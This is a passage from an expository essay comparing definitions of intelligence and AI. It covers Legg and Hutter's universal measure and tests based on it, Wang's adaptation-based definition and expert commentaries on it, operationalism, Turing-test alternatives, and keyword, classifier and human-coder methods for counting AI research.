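No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. Legg and Hutter compare this with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity, although no finite set of tests can rule out every regularity. If they defined randomness by the tests instead, someone could design an orderly sequence that passed them all. The comparison is a good defence of the formula as a definition, but the formula isn't an operational definition, because it gives no procedure that anyone could complete.

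Critics also object that the formula ignores limits on time and memory, which Wang includes in his definition. Legg and Hutter reply in *Universal Intelligence* that if such limits are unavoidable, there is no need to mention them, and if they are avoidable, a machine without them would still be intelligent. They add that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

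The rat example is persuasive about size, but less so about speed. The agent and environment take turns, so the environment always waits for the next action, whereas real traffic doesn't wait for a slow driver. A program that needs a century to choose each move gets the same score as one that needs a second. The formula does reward agents that learn in few attempts, which Legg and Hutter describe as data efficiency, but it doesn't penalize them for using more computation.

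The formula also reduces every goal to a reward, because an agent may not understand language. People can't explain a trick to a dog, but they can give it a treat when it gets the trick right. The dog's goal is always to get treats, but the trainer can give them for almost any task. Reward can represent a chess result, an exam mark or a correct guess about coins.

The formula is less suitable for Sternberg's definition, one of the ten that Legg and Hutter started from. Sternberg defines intelligence as skill at achieving whatever people want from their own lives, and part of that skill is choosing goals. In the formula, the environment sets the goal through the rewards it gives. Legg and Hutter admit that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets the environment and issues rewards. They don't want the agent to control its own rewards, because it could give itself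 the maximum, much as a person might take drugs. A separate goal system would prevent this, but the agent still wouldn't choose what to pursue.

### Tests based on the formula

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) built a test that avoids calculating K. It generates random programs in BF, a programming language with eight basic symbols, and uses each program as an environment. Short programs are more likely to be generated, so simple environments automatically count for more. The test discards programs that take over 1,000 steps in one turn. It runs each of the others twice, once with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random should score zero.

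With 100,000 turns per environment, the agents finished in the expected order, from random choice up to MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI. But MC-AIXI learned slowly and lost its lead in shorter tests. The order is encouraging but weak evidence, since it shows only that the results matched the designers' expectations. Small changes to the BF machine made little difference, but Legg and Veness tried no other kind of machine.

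Two papers from 2025 take other routes. *The KoLMogorov Test* makes complexity the task by having language models compress text, audio and DNA data by writing programs that reproduce it. The models tested, including GPT-4o, did very poorly, but they are now well out of date. *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, which studies energy efficiency, calls the original measure "practically uncomputable" and replaces it with a weighted sum over a finite set of tasks. Anyone can calculate that sum, but someone has to choose the tasks and weights, which Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid.

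*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) describes a test that uses language models as reference machines. It replaces Kolmogorov complexity with Leonid Levin's version, which is computable because it adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. The "programs" are hints in ordinary English, and a hint counts as short if the reference model assigns its wording a high probability. In one example, the sequence begins H, H, L, B, B, C, and the hint "chemical elements" helps to explain it. The system being tested is given the start of a sequence without the hint and has to supply the next five terms.

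An automatic process generated 151 sequences. It rejected those that had another, similarly simple continuation or that the reference model couldn't complete even with a hint. With Qwen3-14B, a small open model, as the reference, 51 sequences remained. The twelve language models tested did worse on more complex sequences (a correlation of −0.79). The hardest sequences were far too difficult for even the strongest model, so the test can also measure stronger models.

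Hernández-Orallo argues that using a language model makes the choice of machine meaningful to people, but admits that it introduces a bias towards English and Western culture. The choice still affects the ranking. In the published results, Claude Haiku 4.5 is about 10 bits ahead of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, but about 20 bits behind with Phi-4. This is the same kind of reversal as in the toy example, although some of it may be due to chance or to the questions, since Phi-4 approved only 38 sequences.

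The test also covers less than the formula, because continuing a sequence doesn't involve exploring an environment or dealing with the consequences of an action. Legg and Veness had made the same criticism of an earlier version of the test.

Legg and Hutter now use the measure more loosely. Both contributed to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI beyond human level, which says that its use of the score "is not literal". The score provides a continuous scale, so the report doesn't need to say exactly where AGI begins. It instead describes AGI by comparison with people, as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks.

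Genewein and colleagues also say that the measure should apply to a language model's architecture and training method, which can be fairly compared with AIXI because AIXI is a way of learning. A trained model already knows a great deal, so researchers should compare it with AIXI only after giving AIXI the same training data.

They accept that a specialised system may beat AIXI on a particular set of tasks, although AIXI must eventually outperform it as the set grows. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) had given the example of Google's self-driving car, which would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving, though no passenger would prefer to have AIXI drive. Genewein and colleagues therefore consider limiting the measure to tasks of current or future human interest. A strict limit would invalidate many of the mathematical guarantees about AIXI, and someone would have to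 decide which tasks interest people.

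## Wang's single definition, and how other experts judged it

Since 1995 Wang has defined intelligence as an information-processing system's capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". This definition depends on limits on time and memory, which Legg and Hutter leave out of theirs.

### Finite, real-time and open

Whether knowledge and resources are sufficient depends on the problems the system has to deal with. For Wang, a system has sufficient knowledge if it knows a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and sufficient resources if it can afford to run that procedure, chiefly in time. An intelligent system normally lacks one or both. Wang breaks this down into three conditions:

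- Finite: the system's speed and memory stay roughly constant, so it has to manage them carefully.
- Real-time: new tasks can arrive at any moment, even while the system is busy, and a solution loses value the longer it takes.
- Open: the system has to cope with any information or task that reaches it in a form it can take in, even if the information contradicts its beliefs or the task is beyond its skills.

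A doctor in a busy emergency department works under all three conditions. She can attend to only so much at once. Patients arrive while she is treating others, and a correct diagnosis may be useless if it comes an hour late. Any patient may have an illness she has never seen.

Wang's definition draws partly on Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality", which describes people who make choices without considering every possibility. But limited resources alone don't meet Wang's conditions, because a system with limited resources can still accept only the tasks it already knows how to do, like a clinic that treats only sprained ankles. The conditions apply to the system's overall situation, however, so a doctor is still intelligent when she does something routine.

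### Why the attempt counts

A system in this position can't be sure that any solution is correct or the best available, because the future may differ from the past and there isn't time to consider every relevant possibility. It can only adapt, which for Wang means using past experience to predict what will happen and dividing limited resources among unlimited demands.

Adaptation in this sense is the attempt, whether or not it succeeds. Suppose a gardener notices that the last frost has come before 1 May in each of the past ten years, and starts planting on that date. A frost on 10 May then kills the seedlings. The change still counts as adaptive because Wang judges it by the experience the gardener had at the time, so the gardener's intelligence does not depend on later weather.

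Adaptation also has to happen within a single system's lifetime and depend on that system's own experience. Evolution doesn't qualify, because variations arise regardless of experience and the environment selects among them afterwards. According to Wang, the opposite of intelligence is "having a constant and invariant ability", which people call instinct in animals and computation in computers. Instinct is usually simpler and more efficient in a stable environment, and neither instinct nor intelligence works in a completely unpredictable one. Intelligence has the advantage only when the environment changes, but not too quickly or radically.

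### Why a sorting program fails

A program that puts names in alphabetical order has a method that works for every list. With merge sort, a standard method, sorting a million names takes at most about 19 million comparisons, which an ordinary computer can easily do. The program therefore has sufficient knowledge and resources for its only problem. It isn't open, because it can't do anything with a request to translate the names. It doesn't work in real time, because it starts when it is given a list and takes as long as it needs. It also doesn't adapt, because after a thousand lists it still sorts the next one in the same way.

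Small improvements to a sorting program wouldn't be enough to meet Wang's definition. A version that stopped at a deadline and returned a partly sorted list would handle time pressure but learn nothing. Another version might record which of several sorting methods had been fastest on its owner's lists and switch to that one. This would be a limited form of adaptation, but the program would still accept only lists and would already have a perfect method for sorting them.

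Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, argues more briefly that traditional software isn't intelligent because it can't create new programs. He thinks this also explains the AI effect, in which people end up calling such software "just algorithms", and that they are right to do so because it was never intelligent. The argument works for sorting, but it is harder to apply to language models, which now routinely write new programs, often to solve the task they have just received. In 2020, Thórisson could still say that nobody knew how to make machines do this effectively.

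Wang's contrast between intelligence and computation is less clear than the example suggests, because every computer runs algorithms. Wang accepts that computers do this, but says an intelligent system puts fixed steps together anew for each case, based on its experience. The same request may therefore lead to different steps next time, and the system has no algorithm for that type of problem as a whole.

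Rapaport replies that nobody claimed a single algorithm had to do everything, and that AI researchers have relied on heuristics from the start. He defines a heuristic as an algorithm for one problem whose solution is good enough for another. For example, a delivery driver who always goes to the nearest remaining customer perfectly solves the easy problem of finding the closest next stop, and the resulting route is a tolerable answer to the hard problem of finding the shortest round trip. On this view, coping with scarce resources is a kind of computation.

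The disagreement is partly about what counts as the input. A system's behaviour can be a fixed function of everything it has ever experienced, as in Wang's own condition for Principle-AI, but it is not a fixed function of the current request alone, because the answer also depends on what the system has learned. Wang's contrast with computation therefore holds when someone describes the system one task at a time, but not necessarily when they describe its whole history.

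### Carnap's requirements

Wang uses Carnap's four requirements to defend the definition but doesn't score it. He says what matters is which available definition is best. Some obvious difficulties can be weighed against his case.

| Requirement | Wang's case | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to common use | Includes people and leaves room for animals and machines, but excludes ordinary programs | Some experts with ample knowledge may not qualify |
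| Exactness | Separates intelligence from computation | "Adapt" and "insufficient" need long explanations |
| Fruitfulness | Guided the design of his reasoning system, NARS | The main evidence comes from his own project |
| Simplicity | Derives many features of intelligence from one principle | The short sentence can't be applied without its explanation |

Wang supports the claim of similarity with Jean Piaget's description of intelligence as the most highly developed form of mental adaptation. Psychologists seldom mention insufficient knowledge and resources. Wang thinks this is because they mostly compare people with one another, and can take it for granted that everyone has too little knowledge and time. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that psychologists agree with him. Better support comes from the psychologists Medin and Ross, who wrote in 1992 that much intelligent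 behaviour consists of strategies for coping with "too little information and too many possibilities".

Experts have disagreed about whether Wang's definition is exact. Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, say the definition does well on all four requirements. Stone says it fails on exactness, because readers need two and a half pages of explanation to understand "insufficient knowledge and resources". Stone is right about the sentence on its own. The three conditions make it much more exact but less simple.

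Wang also wants an exact definition to help people judge degrees of intelligence. He says that one system can be more intelligent than another because it acquires knowledge in more forms, reorganises it in more complicated ways or adapts more efficiently. These criteria can conflict. If one robot learns from sight, sound and touch, and another learns much faster but only from text, the definition doesn't determine which is more intelligent.

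NARS is evidence that Wang's definition is fruitful. It constantly divides its time among more tasks than it can finish, and Wang reports that this produces attention and forgetting without separate programs to simulate them. But he accepts that there may be other ways to build a system that meets the definition. The success of NARS would show that the definition can guide a project, but not that it guides research better than rival definitions.

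Wang judges Legg and Hutter's definition by the same requirements. He admires its exactness and simplicity but finds problems with how well it matches common use and how fruitful it is. The choice between the two definitions therefore depends on how much weight each requirement gets.

### A language model with fixed weights

A language model that has finished training has fixed weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. It can still learn during a conversation. If a user invents a notation for knitting patterns and explains it, the model can use the notation correctly for the rest of the conversation, but it won't retain the notation in a new one.

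Wang's later work, *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), helps to classify such a system. It describes systems by their problem-solving skill at a given time, S(t), and the rate at which that skill changes, S′(t).

| Type of system | Skill over time | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Constant | S′(t) = 0 |
| Learning that converges | Rises, then levels off | S′(t) is positive at first, then approaches 0 |
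| Adaptation | Doesn't have to settle | S′(t) is roughly constant |

The sorting program belongs in the first row. A language model belongs in the second row during training, and moves to the first afterwards if each conversation starts from the same state. Wang similarly describes computation as a process that returns to its initial state after every run, so by this reasoning the model with fixed weights isn't intelligent.

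The result is less clear if the system is one continuing conversation. The model is open to a huge range of requests, and its behaviour depends on what has happened so far. It can learn a lot this way, as when GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games. The conversation is also finite, since a model can take in only a limited amount of text. But Wang requires a system to manage its own limits, and in a basic chatbot the surrounding software decides what to drop when the text gets too long. The chatbot also fails the real-time condition if it waits for each message and nobody can interrupt its reply.

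A system comes much closer to meeting the definition when it saves notes between conversations, decides what to keep and accepts new instructions while it works, even if its weights never change. Wang's definition doesn't specify where a system has to store what it learns. He wrote in 2019 that deep learning had trouble learning in real time from data that arrives piece by piece. That is a reasonable criticism of training, but it doesn't rule out learning that the system stores as text. Researchers could measure whether that learning continues indefinitely or soon levels off.

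*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophy website Daily Nous, raises a similar issue. One contributor suggests that people who say general intelligence requires a body really want a system that receives feedback from its environment and adapts in response. A language model does this without a body when it runs a program, reads the error message and corrects its mistake.

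*Research Community Perspectives* (2025) reports a survey of 303 researchers, whose most widely accepted criteria for intelligence were generalisation, adaptability and reasoning. Adaptability is half of Wang's definition, so this result gives the definition some support. In the same survey, 29 per cent considered the language systems of the time intelligent. But the survey doesn't show that a lack of adaptability was why most respondents didn't, and the systems have improved a great deal since.

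### The survey by Monett and Lewis

Wang's definition did well in an earlier survey. Monett and Lewis (2018), in *Getting Clarity by Defining Artificial Intelligence*, published preliminary results from a project to create a unified message about the goal and definition of AI. They gathered definitions of intelligence, put the full list online and asked people how much they agreed with definitions of human and machine intelligence. Participants could also submit their own definitions.

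Wang's definition drew the most agreement among the 567 respondents, with 58.6 per cent of responses positive. If everyone rated it, about 332 people approved of it and 235 were neutral or disagreed.

Monett and Lewis didn't draw a random sample, though they describe the respondents as a cross-section of professionals. In the call for participants, *Research survey "Defining (machine) Intelligence"*, Lewis let people answer anonymously and asked readers to forward the invitation to "any homo sapiens" who might be interested. A random sample of 567 would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, but there is no way to calculate one for volunteers. Lewis signed the call on behalf of the AGI Sentinel Initiative, so people interested in AGI, Wang's field, may have been more likely to see it.

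Even a perfect sample would mainly show how acceptable people find the wording. This is relevant to similarity to common use, and rejection by almost everyone would have been a bad sign. Acceptability is much weaker evidence of fruitfulness, which depends on what researchers achieve with the definition. Wang himself says that a working definition starts with one researcher or team and may or may not become the common opinion.

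Respondents who agreed with the definition may also have understood it differently. One might think that adapting means succeeding, while another accepts Wang's view that a failed attempt counts. Both could approve of the definition but disagree about the gardener. Respondents could also approve of several definitions, so the 58.6 per cent who approved of Wang's did not necessarily prefer it to all the others.

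In a follow-up paper, *Cognitive Biases Undermine Consensus on Definitions of Intelligence and Limit Understanding*, Monett, Hoge and Lewis (2019) attribute the lack of consensus partly to biases in people's thinking. If biases can make people reject a good definition, they can also make them accept a poor one, which is another reason not to treat the vote as settling whether a definition is good.

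### Twenty commentaries and no consensus

Monett, Lewis and Thórisson then invited 110 experts to comment on Wang's 2019 article. Forty-two declined, 48 didn't answer, and the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published 20 commentaries, with a response from Wang, in *Special Issue "On Defining Artificial Intelligence"* (Monett, Lewis and colleagues, 2020). The contributors didn't reach a consensus. Only 18 per cent of those invited took part, so the balance of opinion among them is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general think, and their arguments are more useful.

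Thórisson gave the strongest praise, calling Wang's definition of intelligence the most important one proposed to date. He wasn't a detached judge, since he was one of the issue's editors and had written a paper on learning with Wang in 2019. But he wanted to change the definition, because "adaptation" can describe evolution or even sand taking the shape of a bucket. He proposed "discretionarily constrained adaptation", meaning that the agent or someone else can freely add constraints, such as doing the dishes before noon or without breaking any. This excludes sand and evolution, but Wang had already excluded evolution by requiring a system to learn from its own experience. Thórisson's wording makes the definition clearer but harder to understand at first.

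Rapaport objects that Wang has defined intelligence, not AI. Wang treats the word "artificial" as a minor issue and says that replacing it with "computer" wouldn't change the underlying problem. Rapaport thinks the word matters because John Searle argued that intelligence depends on biology, which would mean nothing artificial could be intelligent. Thórisson sees no difficulty, since "artificial" means made by people.

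Thórisson's answer is probably enough for someone building a machine, because it defines an artificial intelligence as a manufactured system that meets Wang's definition. But it doesn't establish what belongs to AI as a field. Rapaport is right that the field needs a separate definition, though the lack of one doesn't make Wang's definition of intelligence wrong.

Stone is also thinking of the field. He accepts Wang's definition as one of many but not as the only one, and worries that people will use narrow definitions to decide what counts as AI. He prefers the broad definition from the 2016 Stanford panel report. It describes AI as a science and a set of technologies inspired by the ways people sense, learn, reason and act, although the technologies typically work quite differently. He also rejects Wang's argument that policymakers need a clear definition to judge what AI will be able to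 do. Stone thinks they should make policy for specific technologies in each sector, because AI isn't a single thing.

Wang already accepts part of this in the article, writing that no working definition is the correct one and that researchers may use the name "AI" as they choose, provided they explain what they mean. Wang still thinks some definitions are better than others and that the different research fields may eventually need different names. Stone's broad definition is more suitable for a conference open to all of these fields, but it would be little help to a team deciding what to build, because it allows almost any design.

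Crosby and Shevlin object more directly that Wang's account of intelligence gives too small a part to success at tasks. They describe two kinds of intelligent system that it may exclude. A "Resilient Expert" has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it rarely faces uncertainty. A bee, for instance, can navigate by landmarks, the sun, the polarisation of light and a record of its own movements. A "Fragile Genius" does something brilliant but copes badly with uncertainty, like a composer of symphonies who can't reliably find food or clothes.

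The composer is the weaker example, because composing is itself a task with insufficient knowledge and resources. No procedure exists for writing a great symphony, and there is no time to try every combination of notes. The expert is a harder case. If it learned what it knows from experience and can still learn, it meets Wang's definition even when it has no need to learn, because it keeps the capacity to adapt. But if evolution or an engineer supplied all its knowledge, Wang would call its ability instinct or computation, however impressive it was. Whether that is a fault in the definition depends on whether people want "intelligence" to cover great skill that never changes.

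Wang's 2022 report doesn't mention Crosby and Shevlin, but it offers an answer to them by distinguishing skill, measured by S(t), from intelligence, which is closer to S′(t). Suppose one program scores 90 on a test and still scores 90 after a month of practice, while another goes from 20 to 50. The second program is less skilled but shows more of what Wang means by intelligence. He thinks a person's intelligence can often be inferred from their skill because humans start with similar innate abilities, whereas programs can start with anything.

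This answer makes success matter again, to some extent. If only the attempt matters, a system whose adjustments keep failing is still adaptive, but its measured skill won't rise. The two ideas are compatible if the definition determines whether a system is intelligent and the rate of improvement helps show how intelligent it is. Crosby and Shevlin would then be right that performance matters, but only as evidence of learning.

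Shane Legg also contributed a commentary. Wang is not convinced by his and Hutter's case for leaving out resource limits. He answers in his article that every intelligence test he knows has an explicit or implicit time limit. This is a fair point about testing, but it doesn't show that limits belong in the definition, since an exam can be timed simply for the examiner's convenience.

Wang also objects that Legg and Hutter's mathematical environments let an agent change only its rewards and not the environment itself. That goes too far, since an agent's first action in Leike and Hutter's example determines whether it ends up in "heaven" or "hell". But an agent can't change the rules that govern what follows from each action. Wang's deeper objection is that scientific descriptions of the world aren't the world itself, and that an agent with limited resources needs simpler descriptions that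 leave things out.

François Chollet, another contributor, is closer to Wang because he measures how efficiently a system acquires skills. In 2022 Wang acknowledged the overlap but considered Chollet's original ARC puzzles too specific for NARS because they were entirely visual. A robot with different senses could be highly intelligent and still do badly on them. The newer interactive tests address part of this criticism by including exploration and unknown goals, but they are still visual. Wang thinks any test will be biased because it has to use particular problems, so he would rely on many tests and on how scores change with experience.

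The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton prefers McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. In a conversation published by AIhub, he called intelligence "a simpler thing" than a long account of general talents suggests. According to a summary of his commentary, *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence* (2020), whether a system has a goal depends partly on the observer. Someone who wants a warm room can usefully think of a thermostat as trying to maintain the temperature, while someone repairing it needs to know how the parts work. Sutton considers a system goal-achieving if it is more useful to understand it by its outcomes than by its mechanisms.

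Sutton's account doesn't require a system to learn or to be short of knowledge or resources. A person who only wants a sorted list of names can understand the sorting program by its outcome, so the program could have a little intelligence for that person, though perhaps none for the programmer who has to fix it. Under Wang's definition, the program has no intelligence for either person.

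## Defining AI by a procedure: tests, keyword lists and human coders

Anyone who adopts Wang's or Sutton's definition still has to judge whether a particular program fits it. An operational definition replaces that judgement with steps that others can follow, such as setting a test, searching for keywords or filling in a form.

### Intelligence as what the tests test

Operationalism is the philosophical version of this idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), the physicist Percy Bridgman wrote in 1927 that we mean by any concept "nothing more than a set of operations". On this view, length is whatever people measure by laying a ruler end to end.

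Edwin Boring's definition of intelligence as what the tests measure is the best-known example in psychology, although it dates from 1923, four years before Bridgman's book. Boring had evidence for the definition, though it can sound like an evasion. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, he starts with a large number of people taking a ready-made test. Their scores differ widely, and they can't change them much on a second attempt, however hard they try. When the same people take a different test, the differences between them are about the same.

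The usual objection to operationalism is that if a concept is nothing more than the operations used to measure it, every new test defines a new concept. On this view, someone who measures a field with a tape and then with a laser has measured two different things. Psychologists who revise an intelligence test can't call the new version more accurate, because that would imply that both versions measure something that exists apart from the tests. PhilPapers, an index of philosophical work, describes operationalism as "now widely rejected", and Bridgman soon retreated from his most extreme statement of it.

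The objection does not rule out a more modest position, that people can treat two procedures as measuring the same thing as long as their results agree wherever both apply, as they do for the tape and the laser. Boring's observation about different tests is evidence of such agreement, though it is only approximate.

The journalist Walter Lippmann had already questioned the comparison with physical measurement. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* (1922), he pointed out that people have learned to isolate length and weight in soldiers, bricks and chlorine molecules, but he considered an intelligence test a different sort of measure. The objection is stronger for machines, because Boring described agreement found in people. On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. A program's score on one test is therefore a much poorer guide to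 its score on the next than a person's is.

### The Turing test and its alternatives

Turing offered his imitation game only as a sufficient condition for intelligence, but Legg and Hutter (2007) report in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* that critics dispute even this. Ned Block's giant table of replies could in theory pass the test without any real intelligence, though that objection applies to every test of outward behaviour. The more common complaint is that a machine has to hide its strengths to pass, for instance by making typing errors and doing arithmetic slowly.

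The result also depends on the judges. In one contest, a judge mistook a person for a machine and explained that "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare".

In 2007, Legg and Hutter thought AI was a long way from passing an unrestricted Turing test. Language models can now converse on almost any subject, so the details that the test leaves open matter more. A program could pass a version that consists of a five-minute chat with a casual judge but fail one that consists of a day of questioning by a specialist.

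Legg and Hutter's survey includes several alternatives, and each requires someone to make a choice before testing begins.

| Test | What a machine has to do | What someone has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Pass for a person in typed conversation | Judges, topics and length |
| Text compression | Store a text in as few bits as possible | The text |
| Psychometric AI | Excel at all established tests of human intelligence | Which tests count as established |
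| Turing Ratio | Do well at many tasks, with ratings like those of chess players | The tasks and their importance |
| Smith's test | Build up a score on problems that an algorithm generates | The problem generators |
| C-Test | Continue sequences of known complexity | The machine that defines complexity |

The compression test relies on the fact that the better a program predicts text, the more it can compress it. If a program gives the next character a probability of p, storing that character takes about −log₂ p bits. A character given a probability of 50 per cent takes one bit, and one given 1 per cent takes nearly seven. In 2007 the best programs needed about 1.5 bits for each character of English. People, who also draw on general knowledge and the logic of the text, needed about one.

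Legg and Hutter reported the criticism that a powerful compressor might be hard to turn into a general-purpose AI. That criticism looks weaker now that language models, whose training task is much the same as compression, have succeeded.

### From a definition to a list of words

The Joint Research Centre needed a procedure for counting. Its AI Watch project maps the companies, universities and public bodies that are active in AI, and it can't give each of them an intelligence test. Starting from the expert group's definition, Samoili and colleagues built a list of search terms in five main steps:

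1. They searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for articles from 2005, 2009 and 2017 with "artificial intelligence" in the title, abstract or keywords.
2. They identified 137 specialist journals that had published these articles and collected everything in them from the same three years. This gave 25,600 articles with 57,850 different keywords.
3. They selected from the 300 most frequent keywords of each year, left out generic terms, and added common terms from companies' descriptions of their activities.
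4. They used a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to occur together, to find six topics in 64,000 descriptions of research and industrial activity. They then added the main terms from each topic.
5. They asked outside experts to review the list, and added areas that the texts had not captured well.

The terms belong to a taxonomy with two parts. Core domains are the fundamental goals of AI, while transversal domains cut across them.

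| | Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Reasoning | Knowledge representation; automated reasoning; common sense reasoning |
| Core | Planning | Planning and scheduling; searching; optimisation |
| Core | Learning | Machine learning |
| Core | Communication | Natural language processing |
| Core | Perception | Computer vision; analysis and synthesis of sound |
| Transversal | Integration and interaction | Systems of several agents; robots and other automation; self-driving and connected vehicles |
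| Transversal | Services | AI services |
| Transversal | Ethics and philosophy | AI ethics; philosophy of AI |

People's judgements shape this list. It starts from articles whose authors or indexers had used the phrase "artificial intelligence", and the experts' review at the end led Samoili and colleagues to add knowledge representation and reasoning, one of the oldest topics in the field.

The taxonomy also covers more than the definition it is based on. The expert group defined AI systems, but the taxonomy can count a philosophy department that studies AI ethics as active in AI, even though the department produces no AI system. This suits a project that monitors AI's effects on society, but the total is not a count of AI developers. When the Commission proposed a legal definition in 2021, the Joint Research Centre kept its operational definition as well, because it still had to decide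 what to include in its mapping.

Business surveys need different wording again. The Commission's 2018 strategy defines AI as systems that "display intelligent behaviour". Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, started from this definition for its 2021 business survey, but the draft that Samoili and colleagues reproduce replaces that phrase with examples such as text mining, speech recognition and machine learning. A manager who would hesitate to call invoice-reading software intelligent might recognise it as text mining and answer yes. The new wording should make answers more consistent, but it could raise the share of firms that report using AI.

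### One set of papers, two counts

Samoili and colleagues distinguish intrinsic keywords, which identify AI activity on their own, from ambiguous ones, which also have other uses. Their examples of intrinsic keywords are "deep learning", "face recognition", "swarm intelligence" and "unsupervised learning". The ambiguous keywords include "accountability", "classification", "clustering", "industrial robot" and "service robot".

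The table applies these terms to eight invented papers. The narrow list contains the four intrinsic terms, and the broad list contains all nine. The last column gives the verdict of an imaginary expert who has read the papers.

| Subject of the paper | Narrow list | Broad list | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning to find tumours in X-rays | Yes | Yes | AI |
| Unsupervised learning for clustering customers | Yes | Yes | AI |
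| A service robot that learns its way around a hospital | No | Yes | AI |
| A program that proves theorems in geometry | No | No | AI |
| An industrial robot that repeats one movement | No | Yes | Not AI |
| The clustering of galaxies | No | Yes | Not AI |
| Accountability in local government | No | Yes | Not AI |
| Soil acidity in vineyards | No | No | Not AI |

Of these papers, 25 per cent count as AI by the narrow list, 75 per cent by the broad list and 50 per cent by the expert's judgement. Samoili and colleagues avoid most false matches by counting an ambiguous term only when it appears with an intrinsic one. Taken literally, this rule can't add any papers to the narrow count, because every paper that satisfies it already contains an intrinsic term. It can still help sort papers into subdomains.

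Researchers usually judge a list by its precision and recall. Precision is the share of the selected papers that really are about AI, and recall is the share of all the AI papers that the search selects. They combine the two in a score called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The narrow list has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. The broad list has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.75, so its F1 is 0.60. If the expert decides that just one more paper, the one on the industrial robot, counts as AI, the narrow list's F1 drops to 0.57 and the broad list's rises to 0.73, which reverses their ranking.

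### A classifier trained on researchers' labels

*Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text* (Dunham, Melot and Murdick, 2020), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses labels chosen by thousands of experts. The labels come from arXiv, an online archive where researchers post papers and tag them by subject, subject to review by editors. Dunham and colleagues counted a paper as AI if it had any of six tags: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, natural language processing, robotics or multiagent systems.

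The choice of tags greatly affects how many papers count as AI. Between 2010 and 2019, 107,380 papers had at least one of the six tags, but only 19,964 had the tag "Artificial Intelligence". The archive's editors reserve that tag for areas of AI that don't have their own, such as theorem proving and planning.

Dunham and colleagues then trained SciBERT, a language model for scientific text, to predict the tags from titles and abstracts. They compared it with their own list of 100 search terms and with the publisher Elsevier's method, which uses machine learning to weight 797 keywords. Elsevier had asked outside experts to agree on a set of keywords, but the experts couldn't.

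| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET keywords | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Elsevier's method | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| SciBERT | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

These scores measure agreement with the archive's tags, which put the hand-made keyword list at a disadvantage, since nobody had fitted it to them. Elsevier's method is a fairer comparison because Dunham and colleagues retrained it on the same papers, but SciBERT still did much better.

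*AI Definitions Affect Policymaking* (Murdick, Dunham and Melot, 2020) applied all three methods to English-language papers published since 2010. SciBERT identified 1.73 million AI papers, Elsevier's method 1.42 million and the keywords 1.08 million. Only 18.8 per cent of the papers selected by at least one method were selected by all three.

Differences like these can affect policy. Using SciBERT, Murdick and colleagues found that China overtook the United States in its share of the most-cited 1 per cent of AI papers in 2018. The Allen Institute for AI had projected that this would happen in 2025. The two analyses' definitions of AI overlapped by only 29 per cent, but the analyses also assigned papers to countries and handled tied citation counts differently. The date also varied by subfield. China moved ahead in computer vision in 2017 but had not done so in natural language processing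 by 2019.

How much of each paper researchers search can matter as much as the method they use. Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, used a language model to find papers that use AI as a research method rather than just mention it. Among nearly 350,000 articles from the journal *PLOS ONE*, they identified 2.1 per cent as AI-based from the abstracts and 7.6 per cent from the full texts. Many authors evidently don't mention their AI methods in the abstract, though Castro-Torres and colleagues warn that full texts may produce more false matches.

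### People with a form

Human coders can consider context that a keyword search misses, but they don't always agree. Castro-Torres and colleagues had three people code each of 911 abstracts, and the coders agreed 75.4 per cent of the time on whether a method was AI. Hard cases included the artificial bee colony algorithm, which adapts its behaviour but doesn't learn from data.

CSET ran a larger study of whether people could classify AI systems by type, using frameworks it had developed in discussions with the OECD and the US Department of Homeland Security. *Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021) reports that 361 people recruited online made 1,831 classifications from short descriptions of systems such as a missile defence system and a credit scorer. Each person used one of four frameworks. Frameworks A, B and C covered only a system's autonomy and impact, while D had nine dimensions, including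 the type of data and the intended user.

Aiken called a classification consistent if at least 65 per cent of respondents chose the same level, and accurate if at least 65 per cent matched the experts. With Framework C, 44 per cent of classifications were both. With Framework D, 51 per cent were consistent and 48 per cent accurate. The chance that two respondents agreed ranged from 94 per cent for the impact of the missile defence system to 28 per cent for the autonomy of two systems under Framework A. That framework had four levels of autonomy, so two respondents answering at random would have agreed 25 per cent of the time.

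Aiken recommends descriptive labels for autonomy because Framework C's "action", "decision" and "perception" did better than "high", "medium" and "low", but the evidence for this is weak. CSET's questionnaire, *Classifying AI Systems*, describes the three levels identically in Frameworks B and C and changes only the labels. Yet Aiken attributes C's advantage mainly to more consistent answers about impact, which both frameworks define identically. Chance may explain much of the difference, since only 179 people used Frameworks B, C and D. The evidence for giving people a summary table of the framework is better, because Aiken tested that separately and it improved their answers.

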